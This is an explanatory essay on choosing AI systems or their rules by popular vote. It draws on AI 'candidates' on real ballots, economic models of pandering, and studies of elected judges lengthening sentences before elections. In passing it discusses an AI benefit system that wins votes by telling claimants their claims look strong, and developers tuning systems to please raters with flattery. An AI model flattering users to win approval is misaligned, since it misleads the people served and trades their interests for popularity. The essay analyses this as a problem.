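# Choosing AI systems by popular vote, and what elections reward

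## What does it mean to choose an AI system or its rules by popular vote?

Popular selection of AI means letting the votes or ratings of many ordinary people decide which AI system a community uses, or which rules that system follows. Suppose a city wants an AI system to decide claims for housing benefit, and residents vote on which of two systems to install. System A got 96 of 100 test claims right, but residents who tried it found it curt. System B got 85 right, and residents liked it much better, partly because it told most of them that their claim looked strong. A wins if voters favor accuracy, but if they favor a pleasant manner, B wins and the city gets 11 more wrong decisions per 100 claims.

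A system can apply the law correctly and still treat people in ways they would object to, so accuracy alone does not settle which system ought to win. Competence is how well an official or a system does its task, measured by results that do not depend on how much people like the official or system. Alignment is acting on the values and interests of the people served, as they would judge them if well informed. Popularity is the approval people give at the moment of choosing, whatever its cause. Suppose the city's ballot also includes a System C, which decides 92 out of 100 claims correctly. When a claimant's papers are incomplete, C asks for the missing document, while A refuses the claim. The law permits both, but residents who had heard both explained would prefer C's approach. A is then the most competent system, C the best aligned and B the most popular.

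That definition of alignment is one position in a debate about what AI should be aligned with. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) distinguishes between aligning AI with a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences (what their choices show), ideal preferences (roughly, what they would want with better information), interests and values. Instructions can differ widely from intentions. In one of Gabriel's examples, developers trained an AI agent to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners, and it went round in circles collecting points without finishing the race.

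A ballot records revealed preferences. Alignment as defined above is closer to ideal preferences and interests, so a vote can be evidence of alignment but cannot settle whether a system is aligned. Gabriel argues that learning from people's existing choices cannot by itself make AI ethical, since people can be mistaken. But he also asks who has the right to pick the principles an AI system follows, and argues that where moral beliefs differ, the task is to find a fair way to pick those principles, so that some people do not impose their views on others. Voting is an obvious candidate. If city officials overruled a vote for B and installed C, saying that residents would prefer C "if well informed", residents could fairly ask how the officials knew.

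### What people vote on, and whom the result binds

On the city's ballot, residents choose between systems. The city could instead hold a yes-or-no vote on keeping its current system, in which case voters would know something about that system's record and perhaps nothing about its replacement. Or it could ask residents to vote on a specification (sometimes called a constitution), a written statement of how an AI system should behave, which developers use to train or judge the system. Residents might vote that any system must ask for missing documents before refusing a claim. That is a question about values, which people can answer without knowing anything about error rates. Somebody would still have to test whether the installed system follows the rule. Developers have already asked members of the public questions about specifications.

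All of these are collective choices, and they bind the people who voted the other way. By contrast, someone who picks a chatbot for her own use sees the answers she gets, can switch later, and doesn't impose her choice on anyone else. In the city's vote, most voters may never claim housing benefit, and the claimants get whatever the majority liked. Public rankings of chatbots fall between the two. Each user votes on the answers he sees, but once developers build their systems to do well in the ranking, his vote helps shape what everyone is offered.

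### Selection effects and incentive effects

A vote can change the quality of decisions by changing who does the job. This is the selection effect, and it occurs when the city's residents install B and the maker of A loses the contract. A vote can also have an incentive effect, changing how the holder of the job behaves before the next vote or how developers build a system that has to face one. If the city plans to vote again in two years, A's developer has a reason to make A friendlier, and perhaps to have it reassure people whose claims are weak. The developer's interest in the contract is enough to cause this, even if the system itself doesn't want to win.

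Researchers can isolate the incentive effect in human officials by following one person over time. If a judge gives longer sentences in the months before an election and shorter ones afterwards, selection cannot explain the change, because the judge is the same person. A lasting difference between elected and appointed judges is harder to interpret, since either selection or incentives could produce it.

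The two effects can conflict. Fear of defeat may make a badly chosen official do what the public wants, but it may also push a well-chosen one to pander, doing what voters now favour while knowing they would reject it if well informed. Sanford Gordon (2024), a political scientist at New York University who reviewed the research on judicial elections, notes that officials are more tempted to pander when they care a lot about staying in office and when voters are unlikely to learn much about the matter before the next election.

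### AI candidates on real ballots

Several electorates have already had what the press called an AI candidate. In April 2018 Michihito Matsuda ran for mayor of Tama, a city in western Tokyo, and urged residents to let artificial intelligence set policy from the city's data, according to SoraNews24's *Candidate running for mayor in one of Tokyo's districts* (2018). Some reporters took Matsuda for a machine. A news story preserved on News Sniffer, which tracks changes to press articles, describes a robot that won 4,000 votes and finished third in a race that the incumbent, Hiroyuki Abe, won comfortably. Tama City's official turnout table, *多摩市長選挙投票状況*, shows that 44,788 of 123,100 eligible residents voted, so Matsuda received about 9 per cent of the votes cast.

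The robot candidate was Matsuda himself. Philip Patrick explained in *The Spectator* that Matsuda formally stood as a "representative of AI" in a later campaign because the rules do not let machines run for office. Matsuda had also run for mayor of Tama in 2014, when he received 3,509 votes to Abe's 31,828, according to SoraNews24. He may therefore have needed only about five hundred new supporters to reach his 2018 total.

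In the British general election of 4 July 2024, voters in the constituency of Brighton Pavilion could choose "AI Steve". NDTV described it as an avatar launched by the businessman Steve Endacott, which could hold up to 10,000 conversations at once, discuss issues with voters and offer policy ideas. The official result, UK Parliament's *Election for the constituency of Brighton Pavilion on 4 July 2024*, gives it 179 of 52,363 valid votes, or 0.3 per cent. It came last of eight candidates, 78 votes behind the Monster Raving Loony Party, a joke party. *AI Steve*, a page on the British voter-information site Who Can I Vote For?, lists 487 votes for Endacott as a Conservative in a Rochdale council ward in 2022.

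Seven weeks after the Brighton vote, Victor Miller ran in the primary for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming. He promised to leave every governing decision to VIC, a customised version of ChatGPT, and to serve as its "humble meat avatar", according to Denver7's *Cheyenne's 'AI for mayor' concedes after voter turnout shows overwhelming preference*. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, does not allow its use for political campaigning and shut down his account, so he opened another. Miller received 327 votes (3.0 per cent) in the primary on 20 August, against 6,290 for the incumbent, Patrick Collins, according to Ballotpedia's *Mayoral election in Cheyenne, Wyoming (2024)*.

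In the most recent case, the name Gaitana IA appeared on Colombian ballot papers on 8 March 2026, for the Indigenous seat in the Senate and for a seat in the House of Representatives. Acosta (2026), in *Gaitana IA*, reported that it won under 3,000 votes, less than 2 per cent of those cast for the Indigenous seat. The project's own co-founder, Natalia Aase, sought to correct the headlines. She told Acosta that humans were leading the project and that Gaitana was a tool for reaching consensus, developed by young members of a Senú community. Subscribers would propose and debate measures online, at least 100 people would have to approve a decision, and two human candidates, Carlos Redondo Rincón and Luz Rincón, would carry the results into Congress.

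The Cheyenne result does not show that voters oppose having AI in office, though Denver7 read it as a clear preference for human decision-making. Miller was challenging a sitting mayor, and he still finished ahead of one human rival, Buddy Tennant, who got 292 votes. In all four places a human would hold the office, so a vote for or against the "AI" was also a vote on a particular person and on the whole idea of handing government to software. None of the ballots offered a choice between two AI systems for the same job, and none of the systems had governed before, so voters had no record to judge. These results therefore cannot show whether an electorate would pick an accurate system over a charming one.

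Albania's Diella has gone further into government than any of these candidates, without being elected. Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it in September 2025 as a virtual minister and promised that public tenders would become "100% incorruptible". The German broadcaster DW reported that Diella was not on the list of 16 cabinet members the president approved on 15 September, and that the decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running Diella. The Albanian Government's website describes the arrangement in the same way.

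*World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) reports that the actor Anila Bisha has sued the government, claiming that officials used her face and voice for Diella's avatar without her consent. A year after Diella's launch, ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reported that the agency that developed it was under investigation over an alleged scheme to rig tenders. Albanians who object cannot vote on Diella directly, but they can vote against Rama at the next general election, where procurement software will be one issue among dozens.

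### Why elected judges are a useful comparison

Evidence on what elections reward has to come mostly from human officials, and judges in the American states are an unusually good match for an AI system that decides cases. Their work is expert, and few voters watch it. Gordon reports reformers' worry that voters know little about judicial candidates' qualifications and rely on cues unrelated to legal ability. Judges also have to use discretion, since the law is often vague or doesn't address the question, and their rulings can affect many people besides the parties to a case, so citizens want some say in who becomes a judge. Gordon writes that people would like judges who are qualified and who also share their values, which in an AI system would be competence and alignment.

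The courts are also useful for research. Trial judges see large numbers of similar cases, and most jurisdictions assign them criminal cases at random, so a difference between two judges' sentences is less likely to come from differences between their defendants. Comparing states is riskier, because Alabama and Massachusetts differ in much more than how they choose judges. But in Kansas, some judicial districts elect their trial judges and others appoint them, all under the same state law.

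The comparison with judges is weaker on measuring competence. The city in the example could run A, B and C on the same hundred claims before the vote and publish the scores. Nobody can do that with three candidates for a judgeship, and much of what judges decide has no agreed right answer to score them against. Gordon makes this point about sentencing. Judges who grow harsher as an election approaches may be abandoning good judgment, or they may be giving up a leniency that the public had reason to dislike. Researchers can more safely condemn inconsistency, where similar defendants get different sentences because one was sentenced closer to an election.

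American states choose judges in several ways. Rival candidates may run in partisan elections, which show party labels on the ballot, or nonpartisan elections, which don't. In a retention election, a sitting judge faces a yes-or-no vote with no opponent. Under merit selection, the governor appoints a judge from a nominating commission's shortlist, and retention elections often follow. Elsewhere, the governor appoints judges without a commission, or the legislature chooses them. Many states use one method to select a judge and another to decide whether the judge stays. Gordon's counts, published in February 2024, cover state supreme courts; a state may use other methods for its lower courts.

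| Method | States using it for a justice's first term | States using it for later terms |
|---|---|---|
| Partisan election | 7 | 5 |
| Nonpartisan election | 14 | 13 |
| Retention election | – | 18 |
| Governor appoints, on a commission's recommendation (merit selection) | 22 | – |
| Governor appoints, without a commission | 5 | – |
| Legislature appoints | 2 | – |
| Reappointment by governor, legislature or commission, or a mixed method | – | 11 |
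| No later term: justices serve until retirement age or for life | – | 3 |

Voters choose new supreme court justices in 21 states and decide whether sitting justices keep their seats in 36. State appellate and trial courts have about 10,000 judges in all. Gordon, citing a 2002 article, reports that 87 per cent of them face an election at some point. Hardly any other country elects judges. The American Bar Association, the national lawyers' organisation, has opposed the practice since the 1930s and recommends that governors appoint judges from a commission's list. In 2003 one of its commissions went further and proposed a single long term, of 15 years or until a fixed retirement age, with no reselection. Judges would then not have to worry about losing an election, but the public would be unable to remove those whose values it did not share.

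## Why might an election reward something other than good decisions?

In *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians* (1999), the political scientist James Fearon compares two functions of elections, selecting good politicians and punishing poor performance. These correspond to the selection effect and the incentive effect, respectively. He defines one person as accountable to another if she is supposed to act on the other's behalf and the other can punish or reward her for how she does it.

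Choosing the better candidate for the next term can conflict with punishing an incumbent for a poor record. Suppose an incumbent has done little for four years but is still more able than her challenger. A voter who cares only about the next four years should keep her, and an incumbent who foresees this has little reason to fear dismissal. The threat of dismissal is believable only if voters lose nothing by carrying it out. The conflict disappears if laziness is itself the quality voters want to avoid, because a poor record is then also a reason to expect poor work in future.

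Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei (2025), in *Replacement and Reputation*, study a long run of elections in which some politicians always put in effort and the rest are opportunists who may shirk. Good long-run results are always possible but not guaranteed. Even where conditions favour strong incentives, voters and politicians can settle into either lasting effort or some lasting shirking. Where conditions are less favourable, elections never fully discipline the opportunists, and selection matters more.

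Elections that make officials work harder can also make it harder for voters to pick the able ones. *Accountability and Information in Elections* (Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg, 2017) presents a model in which results depend on an official's ability, her effort and luck, and voters see only the results. Suppose that with little effort an able official decides 80 claims in 100 correctly and a weak one 60. Fear of the next election makes both work hard, and they score 90 and 86. The public gets better decisions before the vote, but because luck also affects the scores, voters can hardly tell the two officials apart. They are then more likely to re-elect the weak one, who goes back to 60 once she faces no further election.

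Ashworth and colleagues show that this trade-off arises when extra effort narrows the gap between able and weak officials. Effort can also widen the gap, as in their example of a politician who designs an ambitious reform and whose work achieves more if she has good relations with the bureaucrats who must carry it out. In such cases, stronger incentives also help voters tell able officials from weak ones.

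### Politicians, judges and referendums

In these models voters can recognize a good result when they see it. *The Politician and the Judge* (Maskin and Tirole, 2004) considers the case where they may not. Its model has two periods, and in each one somebody must choose between two actions. One action is right, meaning that voters would choose it if fully informed. Voters don't know which action is right, but they think one is more likely to be, and this is the popular action. The probability that the popular action is right, p, is above one half. It may be only slightly above for a technical question, and much higher for a familiar question about basic values.

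In Maskin and Tirole's model, officials know which action is right, but they don't all want to take it. A congruent official wants what informed voters would want, and a non-congruent official wants the opposite. Voters can't tell which kind they have. The chance that an official is congruent is c. Every official values holding office for its own sake and also gets some satisfaction from taking the action she prefers, which Maskin and Tirole think of as leaving a legacy.

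The model compares three ways of deciding:

- Under direct democracy, voters choose the popular action in both periods, so the expected number of right decisions is 2p.
- A "judge", Maskin and Tirole's name for any official who keeps her job whatever she does, follows her own preference both times. The expected number is 2c.
- A "politician" has to win a vote between the two periods. An elected judge is a politician in this sense.

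Suppose voters learn nothing before the election about whether the first decision was right. A politician who values her office more than the decision takes the popular action, even if she knows it is wrong. After the election she follows her own preference. The expected number of right decisions is p + c, which is halfway between the numbers for the other two arrangements and so is never higher than both. A politician who values the decision more than her office follows her own preference from the start, and voters re-elect her if she took the popular action. The table shows all four cases for two invented pairs of values.

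| Who decides | Expected right decisions, out of 2 | Voters know little (p = 0.6, c = 0.8) | Voters know a lot (p = 0.8, c = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters directly | 2p | 1.20 | 1.60 |
| Judge | 2c | 1.60 | 1.20 |
| Politician who cares most about office | p + c | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| Politician who cares most about the decision | c[1 + c + 2p(1 − c)] | 1.63 | 1.34 |

The last row shows how rewarding popularity can both help and harm voters. When voters know little, 44 of every 100 such politicians lose their seats, and 32 of those 44 are congruent officials who correctly did the unpopular thing. Yet 86 per cent of those who keep their seats are congruent, compared with 80 per cent of the replacement pool. Popularity is weak evidence of alignment here, and voters gain slightly by using it. But they lose more than they gained once officials start choosing the popular action to keep their seats.

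### How soon voters learn the truth

Voters often find out whether a decision was right, but what an election rewards depends on whether they find out before they vote. Suppose a public-spirited mayor has read an engineer's report and knows that a busy bridge should close for a year. Most residents think the bridge is fine. Doing the right thing is worth G to her, and keeping office is worth V. With probability q, residents learn the truth before the vote, in which case they re-elect her only if she closed the bridge. Otherwise, they re-elect her only if she made the popular choice and left it open.

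If she closes the bridge she gets G, plus a chance q of keeping her office, for a total of G + qV. If she leaves it open she keeps her office as long as the truth stays hidden, which is worth (1 − q)V. She panders if the second amount is larger, and that simplifies to:

V(1 − 2q) > G

A mayor who values office twice as much as the right decision (V = 2G) stops pandering once q exceeds 0.25. At q = 0.1, leaving the bridge open is worth 1.8G to her and closing it is worth 1.2G. At q = 0.4, these values are reversed. If she values office ten times as much as the right decision, she stops pandering only when q exceeds 0.45. No mayor panders when q is above 0.5, because the right decision then also gives her the better chance of re-election. A mayor who values office less than the right decision (V < G) never panders.

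This is also the condition for what Maskin and Tirole call full pandering, where every official takes the popular action. Quick feedback has a further benefit in their model, because once qV exceeds G, even non-congruent officials can find it worthwhile to do the right thing before the election. But congruent and non-congruent officials then behave alike, so voters cannot tell which ones to vote out, and non-congruent officials who stay in office do as they please in the second period.

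Maskin and Tirole suggest raising q through independent evaluators, such as an audit office, who report on elected officials. The evaluators should not be elected, since they might pander too. In the city choosing between benefit systems, published error rates could serve the same purpose if residents read and believed them. In the model, elected officials also have an advantage on momentous decisions such as going to war. A larger G makes pandering less tempting, so voters can learn something about the official from her choice.

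Snyder (2011), writing for Stanford's business school, describes work by Scott Ashworth and Kenneth Shotts on why elections can discourage correct but unpopular decisions. They call the problem an "asymmetric burden of proof". Voters keep an official who did the popular thing unless somebody proves her wrong, but they keep one who did the unpopular thing only if somebody proves her right. Even an unbiased press can make this worse, because an official considering an unpopular but correct policy may fear that journalists will criticise it by mistake. A timid press, which attacks only when the evidence is overwhelming, can sometimes leave her freer to do the right thing.

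Snyder gives the example of Earl Warren, the governor of California, who faced a difficult re-election in 1950. Warren proposed a law requiring all state employees to swear that they were not Communists. Seven months earlier, he had denounced a similar oath for University of California staff. According to Shotts, Warren's later writings show that he knew the law violated the spirit of the First Amendment and would probably not work.

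Shotts had earlier developed a model of pandering with Brandice Canes-Wrone and Michael Herron. Officials in that model want to look competent, whereas those in Maskin and Tirole's want to look congruent. Chipman (2016) sets out the main results of the earlier model in *Political Machinations*. Early in a term, a leader can make an unpopular decision and hope that the public comes round before the vote. That becomes less likely as the election approaches, so the temptation to pander grows. It is greatest in a close race, because a leader who is far ahead can make an unpopular decision with little risk of losing, and one who is far behind may gamble that an unpopular policy will prove right before the vote.

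Canes-Wrone and Shotts later examined 235 budget proposals that American presidents made between 1972 and 1999. They found that presidents with approval ratings well above or below average were the most inclined to take unpopular positions, according to a report on the research-news service Newswise. That fits the model, but a president who follows public opinion panders only if the public is wrong, and comparing budgets with opinion can't show whether it was.

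### Errors that voters see and errors that they miss

In the bridge example, residents are equally likely to discover either kind of mistake, but voters are more likely to learn that a judge was too lenient than that she was too harsh. Huber and Gordon (2004), in *Accountability and Coercion*, argue that voters know almost nothing about most of what a trial judge does, so one publicised case can decide what they think of her. Those cases nearly always involve leniency. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, reporters cover it, and police officers, victims' groups and ambitious legislators have reasons to spread the story. If she imprisons someone for too long, his complaint is hard to tell apart from those of other convicts, nearly all of whom complain, and proof of a wrongful punishment usually takes years to emerge. Huber and Gordon mention a Chicago judge who lost an election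 in 1986 after acquitting a man accused of attacking a police officer.

A judge who wants to stay in office has a reason to be harsh even if voters dislike excessive sentences just as much as lenient ones. Suppose she believes that probation is right for a defendant, but sees a 1 in 20 chance that he will commit a crime that loses her the next election. Jailing him carries no such risk. She will jail him if she values keeping office more than 20 times as much as getting this one sentence right.

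Suppose office is worth 30G to her on election day, and she discounts it by 10 per cent for each year she has to wait. Ten years before the vote, it is worth only about 10G to her, so she grants probation. A little under four years before the vote, its value passes 20G, and from then on she sends the same kind of defendant to jail.

Huber and Gordon predict that nearly all judges become harsher before an election, and tested this on sentences from Pennsylvania. Other theories of elections predict that officials move towards their voters from both sides, so that lenient judges become harsher and harsh judges become milder.

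The same one-way movement may instead occur because judges are more lenient than the public, so that any move towards the voters is a move towards harshness. In American surveys in the 1990s, about 85 per cent of respondents said that their local courts were not harsh enough. Huber and Gordon doubt that this fully explains the movement, partly because voters or their representatives chose these judges. They also cite a 1989 experiment by Roberts and Edwards, in which almost everyone who read a newspaper account of a case wanted a harsher sentence than the judge had given. Far fewer of those who read a fuller account of the court proceedings thought the sentence too lenient. If that holds generally, a judge who sentences more harshly to satisfy newspaper readers is pandering, because those readers would disagree with the harsher sentence if they knew what she knew.

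### Which jobs suit appointed officials

One way to avoid these problems is not to elect the official. Maskin and Tirole add that when finding the right action takes work, elections can weaken an official's incentive to do it. An unelected judge can act on whatever she discovers. A politician who discovers that the unpopular action is right must either risk her seat or ignore what she has learned, so the discovery is worth less to her. If p is 0.6 and keeping office is worth half of G, a congruent judge would put in effort worth up to 0.4G to find the answer, and a congruent politician only 0.2G. The politician would, however, have a good reason to pay for opinion polls. Maskin and Tirole conclude that technical decisions may be best left to judges or appointed bureaucrats.

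Most appointed officials have somebody to please. *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (Alesina and Tabellini, 2007) compares a politician with a bureaucrat, such as a central banker, who wants to look talented to professional peers and possible employers. In the model, results are the sum of ability, effort and luck. The politician only has to do well enough to look like a better prospect than a replacement, and gains nothing from effort beyond that, whereas the bureaucrat gains from every improvement in his reputation.

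This difference matters most when officials' abilities vary widely. Results are then a better guide to talent, so the bureaucrat works harder to look talented. The politician works less, because her talent will probably decide the election whatever she does. In Alesina and Tabellini's formulas, if the variance of luck is 1 and the variance of ability rises from 1 to 4, the bureaucrat's reward for an extra unit of effort rises from 0.50 to 0.80, while the politician's falls from 0.28 to 0.18.

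They advise giving appointed officials the technical tasks, where ability matters more than effort or where nobody can be sure who has the ability, and leaving the others to politicians. They admit that foreign policy is an awkward case, because it is complex and takes ability, yet politicians usually run it.

Elections can also reward politicians for dividing money unequally. With three voters, a politician can win by giving half of the money to each of two voters and nothing to the third. Because she needs to please only two of them, she can also win with less effort. A bureaucrat told to divide the money equally would do better, if voters could trust him to do so. Alesina and Tabellini cite research by Stuti Khemani on two Indian commissions that distributed money to the states. Payments from the independent commission matched goals of fairness more closely than payments from the commission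 that included politicians.

Maskin and Tirole make a similar point about minorities, which is relevant to any city where most voters will never claim housing benefit. Suppose a new rule has a 70 per cent chance of producing a net gain of 1 for society and a 30 per cent chance of hurting a minority so badly that society loses 4. The majority gains either way, so it votes for the rule, and society's expected loss is 0.5. If unelected officials decide instead, and 30 per cent of them side with the majority, 30 per cent side with the minority, and 40 per cent weigh both interests correctly, society has an expected gain of 0.13. Elected officials may do better than either unelected officials or a direct vote when the danger to the minority is moderate, and the majority may as well decide directly when the danger is slight.

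### When a majority knows more than its members

A large electorate may be much better informed than any one voter. The classic argument for this is the jury theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. Suppose three people vote on a question with a right answer, and each is right 60 per cent of the time, independently of the others. All three are right 21.6 per cent of the time and exactly two are right 43.2 per cent, so the majority is right 64.8 per cent of the time. With 11 voters the figure is 75 per cent, and with 101 it is about 98 per cent. A majority of three experts who are each right 80 per cent of the time is right 89.6 per cent of the time, which is less often than the majority of 101 ordinary voters.

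If these conditions held in a real electorate, p in Maskin and Tirole's model would be close to 1 and direct democracy would be very hard to improve on. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, consider whether the theorem supports public votes on how AI systems should behave. They point out that real voters almost never meet its conditions in full, although weaker versions of the theorem exist. Experts can also vote, and so benefit from the same arithmetic. And the theorem applies only to questions that have a right answer, which is itself in dispute when the question is one of values. (People may be entitled to a vote whether or not they are likely to be right.)

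When voters are right less than half the time, adding more of them makes the majority less likely to be right. If each voter is right 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right 35.2 per cent of the time with three voters and only about 2 per cent of the time with 101.

A shared misleading cue can do the same damage even when the average voter is fairly well informed. Suppose a city votes on many pairs of AI systems. In 70 per cent of the votes, the more pleasant system is also more accurate, and each resident has a 70 per cent chance of choosing it. In the other 30 per cent, the more pleasant system is less accurate, and each resident's chance of choosing correctly drops to 40 per cent. The average resident is right 61 per cent of the time, which seems high enough for Condorcet's jury theorem to apply. But a large electorate will get nearly all of the first group right and nearly all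 of the second group wrong, so it will be right about 70 per cent of the time, and adding more voters will not improve that.

Much therefore depends on how often voters share a mistake. The economist Bryan Caplan argues in *Blame the Principals* that they often do, both about which policies to favour and about how to discipline the politicians meant to deliver them. In Chipman's article, Shotts gives the example of free trade, which voters typically think is harmful and economists think is beneficial. Roberts and Edwards's newspaper readers may also have shared a mistake, since they had all read the same short account.

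### What the theories predict

If judges who are harsher than voters become more lenient as an election approaches, and judges who are more lenient than voters become harsher, that would suggest ordinary responsiveness. If both groups become harsher, that would favour Huber and Gordon's theory, especially where the public is not unusually punitive. The change should be smaller for officials who do not plan to run again, and for decisions whose results voters can check before they vote.

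Re-election rates cannot show whether judges try to please voters, because a judge who always wins may be ignoring the voters or doing everything she thinks they want.

Appointed officials should do better than elected ones on technical work, especially where ability varies widely and voters learn about mistakes late. Their advantage should shrink or disappear on familiar questions of value, where voters' first opinion is usually the one they would keep. It should also depend on whom they have to please, since a judge appointed for life has different incentives from one who needs the governor to reappoint her.

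Voters should pick the more competent candidate when the cues they share are good guides to competence, but a bigger turnout should not correct their choice when the cues are bad. For AI systems, the pandering condition implies that a developer competing for votes or ratings gains most from pleasing answers when users cannot soon check them. Flattery should therefore help the developer more in career advice than in code that either runs or fails.

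## Do elected judges and prosecutors decide differently as an election approaches?

Judges in at least four American states have given longer prison sentences as their next election approached. Elsewhere the evidence is weaker. Elected prosecutors also send more people to prison in election years.

Huber and Gordon's theory predicts that judges become harsher before an election. They examined 22,095 sentences that Pennsylvania judges passed in the 1990s for aggravated assault, robbery and rape. Pennsylvania looks like an unlikely place to find this effect, because a trial judge there wins a first term in a partisan election and then faces only a retention vote every ten years, with no opponent. For each sentence, Huber and Gordon worked out how far the judge was through the term, and they adjusted for whether the defendant had pleaded guilty and for the state's recommended sentence, which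 reflects the crime and the defendant's record.

Huber and Gordon found that a judge about to face voters gave sentences roughly three to four months longer than she would have at the start of her term, an increase of 24 to 37 per cent on the median sentence of about 12 months. Across all the cases, they attribute 2,705 years of imprisonment, or 5.9 per cent of the total, to the approach of elections. A stricter calculation, which compares each judge only with herself at other times, gives 1,818 years. Both figures assume that a judge feels no electoral pressure on her first day in office, so the true total is higher if fear of the next vote makes her harsher from the start.

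### Why the timing points to elections

In Philadelphia, the way courts assign cases makes it unlikely that sentences get longer near an election because the crimes are worse. New judges mostly hear minor cases for two or three years. After that, the court assigns major cases at random, with slightly fewer going to slow judges with a backlog. A judge at the end of her term should therefore see much the same mix of robberies as a colleague who has just begun a term. Huber and Gordon analysed Philadelphia separately, leaving out each judge's first three years, and still found that sentences got longer as elections approached.

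Pennsylvania's judges also face voters in different years, which helps separate the effect of an election from that of a crime wave or a new law. A crime wave would affect both a judge with nine months left in a term and one in the same courthouse with nine years left. Prosecutors there serve four-year terms, so their campaigns can't explain a pattern that follows each judge's ten-year term.

Huber and Gordon also checked whether harsh judges become milder, as they should if elections pull judges towards the average voter. Even the judges they rated harshest were adding about two and a half months to sentences by the end of a term in office. The increase was largest in liberal districts, with no clear change in moderate and conservative ones. Huber and Gordon argue that if sentences rose only because judges were more lenient than their voters, judges in conservative districts would have to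 change the most. These tests are less reliable than the main result because the harshness rating is based only on a judge's age, sex and experience as a prosecutor.

In Washington State, trial judges all face election in the same years, so researchers there needed other ways to rule out coincidence. Berdejó and Yuchtman (2012), in *Crime, Punishment, and Politics*, studied 18,447 sentences for assault, murder, rape and robbery between 1995 and 2006. Sentences were 6.8 months longer at the end of a judge's four-year cycle than at the beginning, about 10 per cent of the average sentence. The increase had several features that point to the judges' own elections:

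- Judges who were about to retire did not become harsher in their last term, although the same judges had done so in earlier terms, when they meant to run again.
- Sentences for less serious crimes, which newspapers seldom cover, did not rise significantly.
- Sentences in neighbouring Oregon, where judges serve six-year terms, did not follow Washington's electoral calendar.
- Judges who had no challenger became more lenient after the deadline for candidates to register, at the end of July. The governor and the attorney general run in the same years as judges, but their campaigns last until November.

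Lawyers could still have produced the pattern if defence lawyers delayed sentencing until after an election, or if prosecutors demanded tougher plea bargains from defendants whose judge would soon face an election. Berdejó and Yuchtman found little sign of either. Cases took only five days longer to reach sentencing at the end of the electoral cycle, a difference that could easily be chance. Defendants pleaded guilty in 87.7 per cent of serious cases just before elections and 89.2 per cent just after, and the recommended sentences barely differed.

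Most of the extra punishment came from sentences above the range that the state's guidelines recommended. Judges exceeded the range in about 6 per cent of serious cases, and the chance of this rose by 3 percentage points over the electoral cycle. When Berdejó and Yuchtman recalculated the results as if no judge could go above the range, the rise in sentences before elections almost disappeared. The law allowed judges to exceed the range so that they could punish unusually bad crimes, but some evidently did so more readily when an election was near.

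Few of these judges faced a challenger. Between 1995 and 2006, Washington judges filed for re-election 456 times and were challenged in a primary 39 times. Four of them faced a challenger in a general election. The possibility of a challenge seems to have been enough to change the sentences they gave.

Gordon and Huber (2007), in *The Effect of Electoral Competitiveness on Incumbent Behavior*, compared 14 Kansas judicial districts that hold partisan elections, where judges can face an opponent, with 17 that hold retention votes, where they can't. Judges in the partisan districts gave more severe sentences. According to Berdejó and Yuchtman's summary of the study, sentences there also rose before elections, but sentences in the retention districts did not. The lack of opponents may explain why sentences didn't rise in Kansas's retention districts, but Pennsylvania's judges had no opponents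 either and still became harsher as elections approached.

### How common are these cycles?

Until recently, all the evidence on trial judges came from four states. Dippel and Poyker (2021), in *Rules Versus Norms*, asked every state for its sentencing records and obtained usable data from ten. They used the same method in all ten states, comparing each judge's sentences for assault, murder, rape and robbery at different points in the electoral cycle.

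The table gives their estimates. The last column is a 95 per cent margin of error calculated from their standard errors, so an estimate smaller than its margin could be due to chance.

| State | How sitting judges keep their seats | Elections with a challenger, 2012–2016 | Change in sentence from start to end of cycle (months) | Margin of error (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | Retention election | – | +15.2 | ±10.1 |
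| Alabama | Partisan election | 31% | +4.4 | ±17.8 |
| Washington | Nonpartisan election | 32% | +4.3 | ±10.8 |
| Tennessee | Partisan election | 37% | +3.8 | ±14.7 |
| North Carolina | Nonpartisan election | 38% | +3.0 | ±2.4 |
| Minnesota | Nonpartisan election | 10% | +2.6 | ±4.8 |
| Georgia | Nonpartisan election | 13% | +1.0 | ±7.3 |
| Kentucky | Nonpartisan election | 33% | +0.3 | ±18.4 |
| Colorado | Retention election | – | −0.5 | ±21.7 |
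| Virginia | Reappointment by the legislature | 0% | −7.7 | ±14.4 |

Dippel and Poyker conclude that sentencing follows an electoral cycle in Pennsylvania, Washington and North Carolina, but they find no clear sign of one in the other six states they studied that elect judges. The first version of their paper, in 2019, reported a cycle in one of eight newly added states, while the 2020 revision, *How Common are Electoral Cycles in Criminal Sentencing?*, found none in six. The figures here come from the accepted manuscript of their 2021 article in the *Journal of Comparative Economics*.

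Of the three positive results, only North Carolina's is statistically significant under both of the methods Dippel and Poyker used to calculate margins of error. Pennsylvania's is significant only under the method used in the table, and Washington's only under the other.

The estimates for the other six states do not show that their judges ignore elections. Alabama's estimate is larger than North Carolina's, but its margin of error is more than seven times as wide. The data for Alabama, Kentucky, Tennessee and Colorado are compatible with a large cycle or with none. Minnesota and Georgia provide better evidence that cycles vary between states, because the increases there are significantly smaller than Pennsylvania's.

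Even if judges' average severity did not change as an election approached, that would not prove that they ignore voters. Huber and Gordon point out that judges may be giving voters what they want all the time, or that some may become harsher while others become milder, leaving the average the same.

Of the states with elections, Minnesota and Georgia are also the two where challengers are rarest, which fits the explanation Dippel and Poyker prefer. When they pooled all ten states, the cycle was about 2.8 months larger in a state where the share of elections that were contested was 10 percentage points higher. Formal rules, such as whether ballots show party labels, were much weaker predictors of the cycle's size. One judge told them that lawyers in that judge's state "frowned upon" challenging a sitting judge, while another described a free-for-all.

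Ten states are too few to establish that explanation, though it is plausible, and Dippel and Poyker call their evidence suggestive. Kentucky and Tennessee have about as many contested elections as Washington but, unlike Washington, show no clear cycle. Dippel and Poyker's measure of how often judges face challengers is also rough. For Pennsylvania's retention elections, where nobody can run against the judge, they used the share of "no" votes instead. They also treat the rate of challenges as fixed in each state. Their figure for Washington is 32 per cent, but Berdejó and Yuchtman's counts for 1995 to 2006 imply a rate below 10 per cent.

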